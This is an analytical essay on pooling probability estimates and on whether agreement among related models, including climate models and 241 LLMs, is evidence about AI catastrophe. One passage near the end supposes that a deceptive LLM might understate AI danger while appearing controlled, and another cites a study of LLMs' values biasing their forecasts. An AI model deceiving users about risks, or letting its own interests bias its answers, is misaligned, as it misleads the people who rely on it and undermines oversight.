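Froolow defended the 1.6% only mildly, expressing a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, conceding that there might be no principled reason for it, and saying that the point of the essay was the spread of risks across worlds. Froolow compared the situation to buying a house that has a 50% chance of fire each year if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and a 1% chance if he didn't. The owner's best move is to find out who did the wiring, and a single average risk hides how much that matters. This is a good reason to report the spread. But until the owner finds out, the chance of a fire is still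 the arithmetic mean of the two risks, weighted by the probability that each applies.

The geometric mean of odds is harder to defend here than it would be for pooling the forecasts of 5,000 people, because each of the 5,000 results comes from a simulated world that combines answers from up to six respondents, not from one person's opinion. Mixing answers this way can lower the average risk when the same people are optimistic or pessimistic at every step. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives risks of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%.

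The essay lists correlated answers among its weaknesses, and Froolow later checked how much the correlation mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. The arithmetic mean of these products was about 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds was about 2.3%. The same 42 questionnaires therefore give 1.6%, 2.3%, 9.65% or 17.3%, depending on whether one mixes answers from different respondents and which mean one uses. Removing extreme answers, as another commenter suggested, raised the 1.6% to around 7%.

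### Agreeing on 10% is not agreeing on catastrophe

If every model's probability is 10%, all three rules give 10%. Like Kauk's LLMs, these models agree on a probability, not an outcome. Converting each answer to "yes" if it is above 50% and "no" otherwise would produce a unanimous "no".

That "no" is misleading, because it would be the same if every model had given a probability of one in a million. If ten engineers each tell a town that its bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing this year, they agree that the bridge will probably stand, but the town should still close it. Whether Kauk's median of 10.0% is alarming or reassuring depends on what one expected and what is at stake, and a count of yes-or-no answers captures neither.

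A pooled figure can also hide disagreement among models. If one model gives catastrophe a probability of 100% and nine give it 0%, the arithmetic mean is 10%, the same as if all ten had given 10%. At least one model is badly wrong in the first case, but in the second neither outcome would show that any model was wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Testing a model that gives 10% requires many questions on which it gives that answer.

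A yes-or-no answer compares the stated 10% with even odds. An update compares it with the probability the forecaster started from.

### Treating stated probabilities as data

Peter Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) sets out a way to combine experts' stated probabilities. The person consulting the experts treats those probabilities as data, much as a doctor treats a test result, and updates on them with Bayes' rule. To do this, they must estimate how likely each report would be if a catastrophe were going to happen and if it were not. *Combining Probability Distributions*, a 1986 review by Christian Genest and James Zidek, compares this approach with pooling rules.

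Some strong assumptions make these likelihoods easy to find. Suppose a reader and ten models all start from the same probability, and each model then studies some evidence and states a new one. Suppose also that each model is calibrated, meaning that when it says 10%, the event happens 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for one report is then the odds the model states divided by the odds it started from. If the reports are also independent given catastrophe and independent given no catastrophe, the reader can multiply their ratios. With s for the starting odds, r for the odds each model states and n for the number of models:

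posterior odds = s × (r / s)^n

Ten reports of 10% then lead to very different conclusions:

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio of one report | After ten independent reports | After ten copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19/9, about 2.1 | about 99% | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 4/9, about 0.44 | below 0.01% | 10% |

If the models started at 5%, each has found evidence that slightly more than doubles the odds of catastrophe. Ten separate pieces of such evidence multiply the odds by about 1,760, from 1:19 to about 93:1. Catastrophe is then almost certain, even though every model considers it improbable, because each model has seen only a tenth of the evidence. If the models started at 20%, each has found reassuring evidence, and the ten pieces together almost rule catastrophe out.

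If the reports are copies, their evidence counts only once, and the combined probability is 10% whatever the starting probability. Real ensembles fall between copies and full independence, so n should be the effective number of independent models rather than the total number. If ten models provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, a starting probability of 5% rises to 19%, and one of 20% falls to a little under 5%.

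Perfect agreement is a reason to suspect copying. Suppose the starting probability is 5% and a calibrated model can report only 10% or 2.5%. For its reports to average 5%, it must say 10% a third of the time. Ten copies of one model would therefore all say 10% with probability one third. Ten independent models would all say 10% only about once in 1,100 times, because their separate evidence would usually point in different directions. A reader who began with even odds between copies and independent models should now favour copies by about 380 to 1. Her probability of catastrophe should be 10.2%, far below the 99% that ten independent reports of 10% would justify. If she had started out ten to one in favour of independence, she would still end at only about 12%. The exact figures depend on the two permitted reports, but closer agreement makes it less likely that the answers come from separate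 evidence.

The starting probability is a bigger obstacle for LLMs. Nobody can ask an LLM what it would have said about AI catastrophe before it learned anything about AI, so if it now says 10%, nobody knows whether evidence raised or lowered its estimate. Nobody can check whether its answers about AI catastrophe are calibrated either.

Extremizing, a common adjustment to pooled forecasts, assumes a starting probability without stating it. It raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. In the study by Satopää and colleagues, extremizing the geometric mean of odds gave the most accurate forecasts, but a power of 2.5 didn't improve the Brier score on the Metaculus questions. That power turns a pooled 10% into 0.4%, the same result as the formula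 above with starting odds of 1:1 and an effective number of 2.5 models. The adjustment makes sense only if the forecasters began at 50% and found evidence against catastrophe. If they began at 5%, their evidence raised the probability, so the adjustment should raise it further but lowers it instead.

### A forecaster who gave up his Bayes factors

One forecaster has published two attempts to adjust his own estimate in the light of what other people think. In the first, from 2025, he considered eleven claims that would each undermine the case for AI doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". From his probabilities for these claims he calculated a 37.5% chance of doom. He thought this was too high, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors", another name for likelihood ratios:

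- 0.75, because past predictions of humanity's doom have all failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters give much lower estimates
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials act as if the risk is small or manageable

The factors multiply to 0.09, which took him from 37.5% to 3.38%. (Another version of the post uses the same factors to go from 30.6% to 2.76%.)

He made an arithmetic mistake by multiplying the probability by the Bayes factor, when he should have multiplied the odds. His 37.5% is odds of 3:5, and multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives a probability of 5.1%. His method also meant that the result could never exceed 9%, even if the eleven claims had made doom certain.

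The factors also overlap, because superforecasters know about failed prophecies and can see how AI companies behave. If their low estimates already take both into account, he counted some evidence twice. Using only the factor for superforecasters would have given him about 10.7%.

He rejected the method in 2026, mostly for other reasons, and dropped both factors. He decided that most past prophets of doom were a poor comparison for leading scientists who warn about their own field, and that a record without human extinctions proves little, since nobody would have survived one to record it. He also now thought that competition or political caution could explain why the developers and officials had seemed unworried, and many of them had begun to warn publicly.

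He still gave weight to the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. But he no longer believed he could express their opinion as a Bayes factor, because Bayes' theorem alone doesn't determine how far to move towards someone he only partly trusts. He took a weighted average instead, with 60% on their figure and 40% on his own, which had risen to 42.2%:

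0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% ≈ 17.4%

Nearly all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.4% came from the change of method. If he had kept the old factors and multiplied as before, his new estimate would have been 3.8%.

He was right that the theorem isn't enough, because it needs likelihoods. His factor of 0.2 amounted to a guess that superforecasters are five times as likely to give such low estimates if doom isn't coming as if it is. But the 60% weight is also a guess, as he admits, and so is the decision to average probabilities. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. A weighted average also has to fall between the two estimates, so it can't represent a case in which he and the superforecasters hold separate evidence that points the same way.

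## The case that agreement among related models carries little weight

Forecasters with separate evidence can together justify a conclusion that none of them would reach alone. Climate scientists often treat agreement among their models as if it worked this way. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker considers whether agreement shows that a prediction is likely to be true, whether it should make scientists more confident in the prediction, and whether it makes their evidence more secure. Each inference holds only under a condition that, in her view, scientists cannot show today's climate models meet.

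### Parker's three arguments

The argument that agreement among models shows a hypothesis is true assumes that at least one model in the ensemble is good enough to predict the hypothesis only if it is true. If every model predicts the hypothesis, that model does too, so the hypothesis is true, and nobody needs to know which model it is. If there is an 80% chance that an ensemble in agreement contains such a model, the hypothesis has at least an 80% chance of being true.

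Neither the way climate ensembles are built nor their past performance establishes that they probably include a good model. An ensemble that covered the full range of plausible models probably would include one, but climate ensembles consist of whatever models research groups happen to have built, and these share simplifications and leave out some of the same processes. Gluck (2023) adds in *Robustness of Climate Models* that nobody knows where the range of plausible models ends, so nobody can check whether an ensemble covers it. Modellers can also tune a model to match past observations, and a good match doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

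The argument for confidence requires less, and Parker considers three versions of it. The Bayesian version is the calculation our reader has been doing. Agreement raises her confidence significantly only if the likelihood ratio is well above 1. Shared omissions and simplifications could lower that ratio by leading all the models to the same prediction even if it is false.

Another version relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Suppose each of the reader's twenty models has a 60% chance of being right, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. One forecast of catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. Twenty independent forecasts together have a ratio of 1.5^20, or about 3,300,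 which would raise her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 99.7%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all twenty models repeat a shared source, which is also right 60% of the time. The probability that all twenty forecast a catastrophe is then just over 6% if one is coming and 4% if none is. The likelihood ratio drops from 3,300 to 1.5, and the reader's probability of catastrophe rises only to 14%, the same as after a single model's forecast. Twenty independent models of this quality would all be right only about once in 27,000 times, so a shared source explains a unanimous forecast far better, even if one was unlikely at the outset.

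One argument for counting agreement as evidence treats the models as a random sample whose average should get closer to the truth as the sample grows. That works only if the models come from a population centred on the truth. Otherwise, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Climate models aren't a random sample in any case, because research groups build on one another's work.

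The argument for security, from the philosopher Kent Staley, concerns how easily evidence could be undermined rather than how strong it is. If one model's forecast depends on a doubtful assumption about clouds, a second model that doesn't need that assumption can serve as a backup in case it is false. But the backup is useful only if its own forecast is good evidence and it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first. Models that share their doubtful assumptions can't serve as backups for one another.

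Parker still considers the expectation of a warmer world well founded, and her conclusion covers only the arguments she examines. She shows that scientists haven't established that agreement has a large likelihood ratio, but she doesn't show that the ratio is exactly 1, so Dethier can reply that it can still be above 1.

### How related the climate models are

Climate scientists have often relied on agreement among models without checking where it came from. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (2010), Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton found 118 articles published since 1990 in six leading climate journals that cite agreement among models to support their results. They found only one limited attempt to develop a measure of how independent climate models are.

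The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on 23 global climate models, some of which were versions of one another. One model from Britain's Hadley Centre was an update of another, and some of the same people had worked on both. Two Canadian models differed only in spatial resolution. Models from separate institutions could be related too, because new research groups commonly started with a version of another group's model and hardly any wrote one from scratch.

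The attempt to measure independence compared the models' outputs and counted models as more independent the more their outputs differed. Pirtle and colleagues object that this measure can count two models as dependent just because both are accurate. They want modellers to compare the models' causal assumptions too. The same problem applies to Kauk's LLMs, whose closely matching answers could come from copied sources or from good judgment.

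In Gluck's example, several models predict that candidate A will win an election, but they all base the prediction on the economy and differ only slightly in how much weight they give to growth in the last quarter. Their agreement is little better evidence than one model's prediction. It would be much stronger evidence if the models made different causal assumptions, with one using the economy, another the candidates' popularity and another the popularity of their policies.

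Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a narrower use of agreement, counting it as evidence only when the models themselves have independent support. Her main example is the warming of the twentieth century. Scientists ran 14 models that include greenhouse gases 58 times in all, and the average result closely matched the observed rise of about 0.8°C. The models represent clouds and ocean mixing in different ways, and each choice usually has some observational support. All of them include the warming effect of greenhouse gases, which is supported by laboratory experiments going back to John Tyndall in the mid-nineteenth century. Lloyd argues that this combination justifies more confidence in the shared cause and, through it, in the models' results.

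Her example also includes five models that leave out greenhouse gases and use only natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions. Their results also converged, but on temperatures that were too low. Agreement alone would have been a reason to believe both groups. Scientists could tell which group was right because they had measured the temperatures.

Gluck points out that Parker and Lloyd don't really contradict each other. Parker asks whether agreement makes a prediction more likely to be true, while Lloyd asks whether agreement and empirical support together give scientists good reason to trust a type of model. Lloyd concentrates on results about the past, which scientists can check. Nobody can check a forecast of existential catastrophe against past catastrophes, so by her standard an ensemble of AI risk models would depend even more on separate evidence for the models' assumptions.

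### What language models share

Kauk's ensemble also consists of whatever models were available. According to Kauk, the models' position plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written, shaped by alignment, the training developers use to influence how a model behaves. The human writing and the alignment could each make many LLMs wrong in the same direction.

If people who worry about AI write about it far more than people who don't, LLMs trained on public text all learn from the same skewed sample. Published polls could affect their answers even more directly. If the researchers who answered a survey were unusually worried, an LLM that repeats the survey's median repeats the survey's error, and a second LLM that does the same adds no independent evidence. Alignment training might also make the answers more similar. If developers generally reward measured answers to controversial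 questions, LLMs will avoid both 0% and 90%, whatever the rest of their training would have led them to say.

Kauk's study doesn't measure how much each of these contributes, but Kauk proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. If LLMs trained this way still produced estimates of about 10%, copied polls couldn't explain their agreement, though shared arguments in the rest of the training text still could.

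LLMs also do badly by Lloyd's standard. Scientists can examine how a climate model represents greenhouse gases and test that part against experiments. Each of Kauk's LLMs gave a number and a short explanation, which may not describe how the model arrived at the number. Researchers know of no component shared by the 241 models that represents how AI leads to catastrophe and that they could test separately.

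### Shared assumptions in structural models

Researchers write down the assumptions of structural models, so it is easier to see what such models share. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, came with two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the code and found that the two models overlap considerably.

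The first model extends the trend in AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given rate of success, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings then take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user reduced the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date was 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

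The second model starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon by the same method as the first model, but over a shorter stretch, and adds five further delays. Both models also make the same kind of adjustment for AI speeding up AI research. When critics attacked the first model, its authors replied that they preferred the second, in which the first model's assumptions matter less. titotal answers that the same criticisms apply to the second model in weaker form.

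The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. When titotal fitted two curves to the same data on past AI systems, they fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms, and a later version of his model treats the 10% figure as uncertain.

If the two *AI 2027* models give similar dates, that is weak evidence that the curve they share is right, because a mistake in it would shift both dates in the same direction. The models aren't copies, since the second also depends on separate judgments about RE-Bench and the later delays. But treating them as two independent forecasts would count the evidence for the curve twice.

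Models of catastrophe itself can also share omissions. Froolow's calculation and the interactive model in Analytica both follow Carlsmith's six steps, so neither covers a catastrophe that people cause by misusing AI. If such a catastrophe is a serious possibility, both understate the total risk, and a close match between their results would not reveal the omission.

### The effective number of models

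A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large ensemble. Suppose each of n models has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², a measure of how large the errors tend to be. Suppose also that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the models' average error is:

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

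The first term in the brackets on the left adds up the n models' own variances. The second adds ρσ² for each model paired with each of the others. If the errors of m models were independent, their average would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the number of independent models that would be as accurate, on average, as the n related ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

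As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation ρ | 4 models | 20 models | 241 models | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 241 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, Kauk's 241 LLMs are equivalent to about two independent models, and an ensemble of four, the size of AIRO's, is equivalent to 1.6. Going from four models to 241 therefore adds the equivalent of less than half an independent model. If some pairs of models are more closely related than others, as LLMs from the same developer may be, the formula still works with the average correlation, as long as all the models' errors have the same variance.

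Averaging can reduce error only so far, because each model's error has a part shared by all the models, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging more models gradually cancels their separate errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. The spread of the models' answers doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error moves every answer by the same amount.

Kauk's figures show how much difference correlated errors could make. For a one-off event, we can treat a forecast's error as the gap between the stated probability and the one that the available evidence justifies. The LLMs' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If their errors were independent, their mean of 10.2% would have a standard error, or typical error, of about 0.3 points. The same answers could also come from models whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, and the standard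 error would then be about 4.6 points, roughly 15 times as large.

The formula describes averages, and it can greatly overstate the weight of a unanimous yes or no. In the jury example with a 10% chance of a shared source, the correlation between the models' errors is 0.1. The formula gives an effective number of 6.9, but the twenty unanimous forecasts were worth no more than a single forecast.

Nobody can observe the errors in forecasts of AI catastrophe, so researchers have to estimate ρ, the correlation between models' errors, from other evidence, such as questions on which LLMs have already been scored. Until someone shows that ρ is low, adding more LLMs of the same kind is a poor way to improve an ensemble. If ρ is 0.5, two equally accurate models with unrelated errors would provide slightly more evidence than all 241.

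## The case that agreement confirms even when models are related

Related models provide less evidence than independent ones, but they can still provide some. Dethier accepts Parker's account of what is wrong with climate models and argues that their agreement can support a hypothesis anyway, sometimes strongly. He thinks that when agreement fails to help climate scientists, it is usually because they are asking a kind of question that agreement can't settle.

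### Separating each model's evidence from the similarity between models

Dethier uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold that separates what each output contributes on its own from the effect of the relations between the models. Let E be the evidence that all n models forecast a catastrophe, and e₁ to eₙ the individual outputs. The similarity of the outputs given catastrophe is:

S(E, C) = P(E | C) / [P(e₁ | C) × … × P(eₙ | C)]

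The numerator is the probability that all the models forecast a catastrophe if one is coming. The denominator is what that probability would be if the outputs were independent. Independent outputs therefore have a similarity of 1, and outputs that tend to occur together have a higher one. S(E, N) is the same quantity given no catastrophe. Myrvold's formula is:

P(E | C) / P(E | N) = [S(E, C) / S(E, N)] × [P(e₁ | C) / P(e₁ | N)] × … × [P(eₙ | C) / P(eₙ | N)]

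The joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios, multiplied by a ratio of similarities. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any evidence and any two hypotheses.

Suppose two models each forecast a catastrophe 60% of the time if one is coming and 40% of the time if none is. Each model's forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the models are independent, they both forecast a catastrophe 36% of the time if one is coming and 16% of the time if none is, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the product of the individual ratios. If they are exact copies, the figures are 60% and 40%. Dividing these by the figures for independent models gives similarities of 60/36, or about 1.67, if a catastrophe is coming and 40/16, or 2.5, if none is. The first similarity is two thirds of the second, and multiplying 2.25 by two thirds gives 1.5, the likelihood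 ratio for a single model.

Dependence doesn't always reduce the joint ratio. Suppose both models forecast a catastrophe 54% of the time given C and 24% given N. They are far from independent, but their similarity is 1.5 under both hypotheses, so the joint ratio is 2.25, the same as for two independent models. If the figures are 54% and 16%, the joint ratio rises to about 3.4. Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* applies the same idea to scientific theories, which gain support when they make different phenomena informative about one another.

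Similarity between the outputs lowers the value of agreement only when it is greater given N than given C. We can call S(E, N) / S(E, C) the similarity penalty. The joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios divided by this penalty.

### Convergence and weak variation

Dethier gives two conditions that together guarantee that agreement supports C over N. The first is that the outputs converge, meaning that each one, taken alone, is more probable given C than given N. The second is that they are weakly varied, meaning that the similarity penalty is smaller than the product of the individual likelihood ratios. This second condition allows N to explain the clustering of the outputs better than C does, as long as that advantage doesn't cancel the combined support that the individual outputs give C.

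Weak variation alone is enough for agreement to support C, because it means the same as the joint likelihood ratio being above 1. Convergence matters because it makes weak variation easier to satisfy. When every individual likelihood ratio is above 1, their product is too, so agreement supports C even if C explains the clustering no better than N.

Exact copies meet both conditions. If each of n copies has a likelihood ratio of r, the product is rⁿ, and dividing it by the penalty of rⁿ⁻¹ leaves r. The extra copies therefore add nothing to the evidence from the first model, but they don't reduce it either.

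Agreement can count against C even when each output counts in its favour, but only if the models are especially prone to agree on a false alarm. Suppose each of two models forecasts a catastrophe 60% of the time given C and 50% given N. If they are independent given C but always give the same answer given N, they both forecast a catastrophe 36% of the time given C and 50% given N. The joint ratio is 0.72, so their agreement is evidence against a catastrophe. This might happen if a dangerous technology led to varied research, while a harmless one led to only a few alarming articles that every model copied.

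Dethier thinks climate scientists would have noticed such a pattern in their own models. When climate models get a prediction wrong, they tend to err in different ways, so large errors usually come with a wide spread of results.

### Ten weak models

To show how easily agreement can become strong evidence, Dethier imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to report a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. On the scale he uses, a ratio of 1.5 is barely worth mentioning. He also applies a similarity penalty of five, which means that the hypothesis being false explains the models' agreement five times as well as it being true. The joint ratio is 1.5¹⁰ / 5, or about 11.5, which counts as strong evidence on the same scale. It would raise someone's confidence from even odds to about 92%, and the reader's from 10% to about 56%.

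The result depends on the penalty:

| Similarity penalty | Joint likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally similar given C and given N) | 57.7 | 86% |
| 5 (Dethier's example) | 11.5 | 56% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 39% |
| 38.4 (exact copies) | 1.5 | 14% |
| 57.7 | 1 | 10% |

Dethier calls the example highly arbitrary but says its assumptions are, if anything, too pessimistic. For AI forecasts, they look optimistic. Suppose again that each model is right 60% of the time, and that there is some chance that all ten repeat a single source that is also right 60% of the time. A chance of about 1 in 830 is enough for a penalty of five, and few people who know how LLMs are trained would put the chance lower than that. If the chance is 1%, the joint ratio is 2.9, which raises the reader's probability from 10% to about 24%.

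The penalty also can't stay at five as the ensemble grows. With a penalty of five, twenty models would have a joint ratio of 665 and raise the reader's probability to almost 99%, but the penalty for twenty exact copies is over 2,200. Dethier's example shows that Parker's criticisms are compatible with a large update, but the size of the update depends on the penalty. Dethier chose his value for illustration, and nobody has measured the penalty for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

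### Whether forecasting models are better than chance

Dethier argues that agreement among models is evidence because few models are worse than a coin flip. Leaving out or simplifying a process makes a model less precise and may push its estimates up or down, but it rarely makes a result evidence for its opposite. He allows for exceptions. For example, scientists might know that a model of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, leaves out a process that adds 3°C. An estimate of 2°C from that model would be evidence for a value of about 5°C, and so against the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C, even though 2°C is inside that range.

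Without specific evidence of such an error, Dethier presumes that climate models are better than chance because scientists test them thoroughly, comparing them with one another in organised projects and with data on the present climate. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) examines why it can be hard to find out what has gone wrong in a model. But climate scientists at least have observations to compare their models with.

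A model of AI catastrophe has nothing comparable. Estimating its likelihood ratio from experience would require knowing how often it forecasts a catastrophe when one is coming and how often it does so when none is. Past cases could at best show how often the model gives false alarms, not how often it would give a correct warning. A model that does well on questions with known answers may still be uninformative about whether powerful AI leads to catastrophe.

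The argument from coin flips also has a gap. Convergence requires each ratio to be above 1, and a model that is no worse than chance may have a ratio of exactly 1. A climate model that calculates its results from physics is probably at least slightly informative about temperature. But an LLM that would repeat the same published arguments in a safe world and in a doomed one has a ratio of exactly 1. Ratios only slightly above 1 don't help much either. Ten models with ratios of 1.05 and no similarity penalty would raise a reader's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. With Dethier's penalty of five, each of the ten would need a ratio of about 1.17 before their agreement counted in favour of catastrophe at all.

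Some influences on an LLM's answers have nothing to do with the evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that an LLM's own values silently shape what it tells users. In one test, researchers asked six LLMs for the odds that the AI bubble would burst within five years. In some versions, the user mentioned a possible investment that would pay off only if the bubble didn't burst soon. A user's investment plans are not evidence about the bubble, so any effect they have on the answer is a bias. LLMs with similar training may share such biases. A bias that is the same whether or not a catastrophe is coming can make a forecast less informative, but it doesn't make the forecast worse than chance.

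LLMs could also be worse than chance for a reason that doesn't apply to climate models. The description of rogue AI in Kauk's prompt includes deception, in which AI systems appear to be under control when they are not. A deceptive LLM might play down the danger, so low estimates would be more common in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Kauk's more expensive models gave higher estimates, which is weak evidence against this. But the study didn't test for deception, and Dethier's presumption can't rule deception out, because the presumption rests on a kind of testing that nobody has been able to do for AI catastrophe.

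Parker holds that the evidential value of individual climate model results is largely unknown, not that it is negative. Dethier replies that, given how scientists build and test the models, a reasonable person may treat agreement as evidence rather than suspend judgment. That reply loses most of its support when applied to AI catastrophe. The reader may still think the ratio is probably above 1, but she would be relying on her own view of how the models work.

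### Hypotheses that can both be true

Dethier defends agreement only as a way to choose between hypotheses that exclude each other, such as a hypothesis and its negation. If every climate model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, then every model also puts it between 1 and 5°C, so the models agree on both ranges. The evidence can't raise the odds of each range relative to the other, so agreement can't favour one over the other.

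The same problem arises with the hypotheses that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, that it will cause human extinction, and that it will cause extinction by escaping human control. Each hypothesis includes the next, so if all twenty of the reader's models forecast the third, they agree on all three.

How much the models' agreement raises the probability of each hypothesis depends on what would have led them to agree. Suppose a reader gives existential catastrophe a 10% probability. That 10% includes 3% for extinction, and the 3% includes 2% for extinction through loss of control. Suppose also that the models have a 40% chance of agreeing on extinction through loss of control if it is coming, and a 20% chance if no existential catastrophe is coming. The table shows the results for three assumptions about the chance of the same agreement if some other existential catastrophe is coming.

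| Hypothesis | Before | Chance is 20% | Chance is 40% | Chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 10% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| Extinction | 3% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Extinction through loss of control | 2% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

If the chance is 20%, the models are sensitive only to the specific outcome they forecast. The probability of that outcome almost doubles, while the total probability of catastrophe hardly changes. If the chance is 40%, the models forecast the same outcome whenever any existential catastrophe is coming, perhaps because people write about that outcome most. Their agreement is then evidence of catastrophe but not of its cause. If the chance is 10%, signs of a different catastrophe, such as a quiet loss of human influence, would have made the models less likely to forecast extinction. The total probability of catastrophe then falls, even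 though every model has forecast one.

Not all the categories in this debate are nested. A civilisation-scale disaster need not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people could permanently lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without such a disaster. Models that agree on one of these outcomes therefore don't automatically agree on the other.

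Dethier argues that most questions climate scientists work on have answers that can be true together. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, although the models' results ran from 2.1 to 4.7°C. The panel had combined several kinds of evidence rather than reporting a range on which the models agreed. Dethier thinks agreement is more useful for the yes-or-no questions the public tends to ask, such as whether human activity warms the planet.

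"Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" is also a yes-or-no question, so his restriction doesn't rule it out. But a government deciding what to do also needs to know when a catastrophe might happen, how bad it might be and what might cause it. A catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100, and agreement on the earlier date can't show which of the two hypotheses the evidence favours.

Kauk's finding about causes doesn't establish that the LLMs agree on the narrowest hypothesis, even though 221 of the 241 named rogue AI in most of their runs at default settings. The question was conditional on the outcome, and the prompt stated that the four causes can interact. An AI race could lead a company to release a system that nobody can control, so naming rogue AI doesn't exclude a race. Multiplying the 10% estimate by the 88% of answers that named rogue AI also doesn't give a valid 8.8%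 chance of catastrophe from that cause, because the 88% is a share of answers, not a probability that any of the LLMs stated.

### What agreement leaves out

Even for a yes-or-no question, the fact that models agree is only part of the evidence. Dethier points out that it leaves out how the models' outputs are distributed. In Bayesian terms, someone who updates on agreement alone isn't using her total evidence, meaning everything she has learned. This does little harm when the omitted details would hardly change the likelihood ratio, but sometimes they would reverse which hypothesis it favors.

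Suppose twenty models each estimate the share of humanity that AI will kill this century, and a reader wants to know whether it will be more than a tenth. She starts with a 10% probability that it will. She thinks the models have a 60% chance of all estimating more than a tenth if the true share is above a tenth and a 30% chance if it isn't, so their agreement alone would raise her probability to 18%. Then she sees that every estimate is between 10% and 12%. When all the models estimate more than a tenth, she thinks the chance that all the estimates fall in this range is 10% if the true share is above a tenth and 50% if it isn't, because models that overestimate slightly would end up there. The likelihood ratio for everything she has seen is (60% × 10%) / (30% × 50%), or 0.4, so her probability should fall to about 4%.

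Dethier therefore prefers statistical methods that use the whole distribution over checking whether the models agree. These methods still need assumptions about how the models' errors are related, but they don't treat an estimate of 11% and one of 90% as the same result.

Knowing the models' outputs more precisely does not explain why they cluster. Whether another model is worth building depends on which explanations of the clustering it could rule out.

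### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new way of getting a result helps confirm that result when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant. He tried other pollens, and they moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which showed that the motion didn't come from a living force in the grains. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that movement within the liquid caused the jiggling.

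Many of these experiments were nearly identical and could have failed for the same reasons, so they were far from independent. They were useful because each changed the one thing that a rival explanation depended on. Schupbach concludes that diversity of this kind isn't a matter of statistical independence.

He also derives how much such a test can add. Let h be the current probability of the favoured explanation, and k the probability of the catchall, which here covers every explanation other than the favoured one and its rival. The new result is almost certain if the favoured explanation is true, almost impossible if the rival is true, and has probability q if the catchall is true. The favoured explanation then has a probability of about:

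h / (h + q × k)

Suppose a reader gives 20% to the explanation that her models agree because they track a real danger, 60% to the rival explanation that they all repeat one source, and 20% to the catchall. Researchers then build a model that never had access to the source, and it also forecasts a catastrophe. If q, the probability of that forecast under the catchall, is 50%, the first explanation rises from 20% to about 67%. Even if q is 100%, it rises to 50%, because the test has removed a strong rival. If she had instead given the shared source 5% and the catchall 75%, the same test with q at 100% would raise the first explanation only to 21%. Another LLM trained on the same source would have added nothing in either case, because it would be expected to agree under both explanations.

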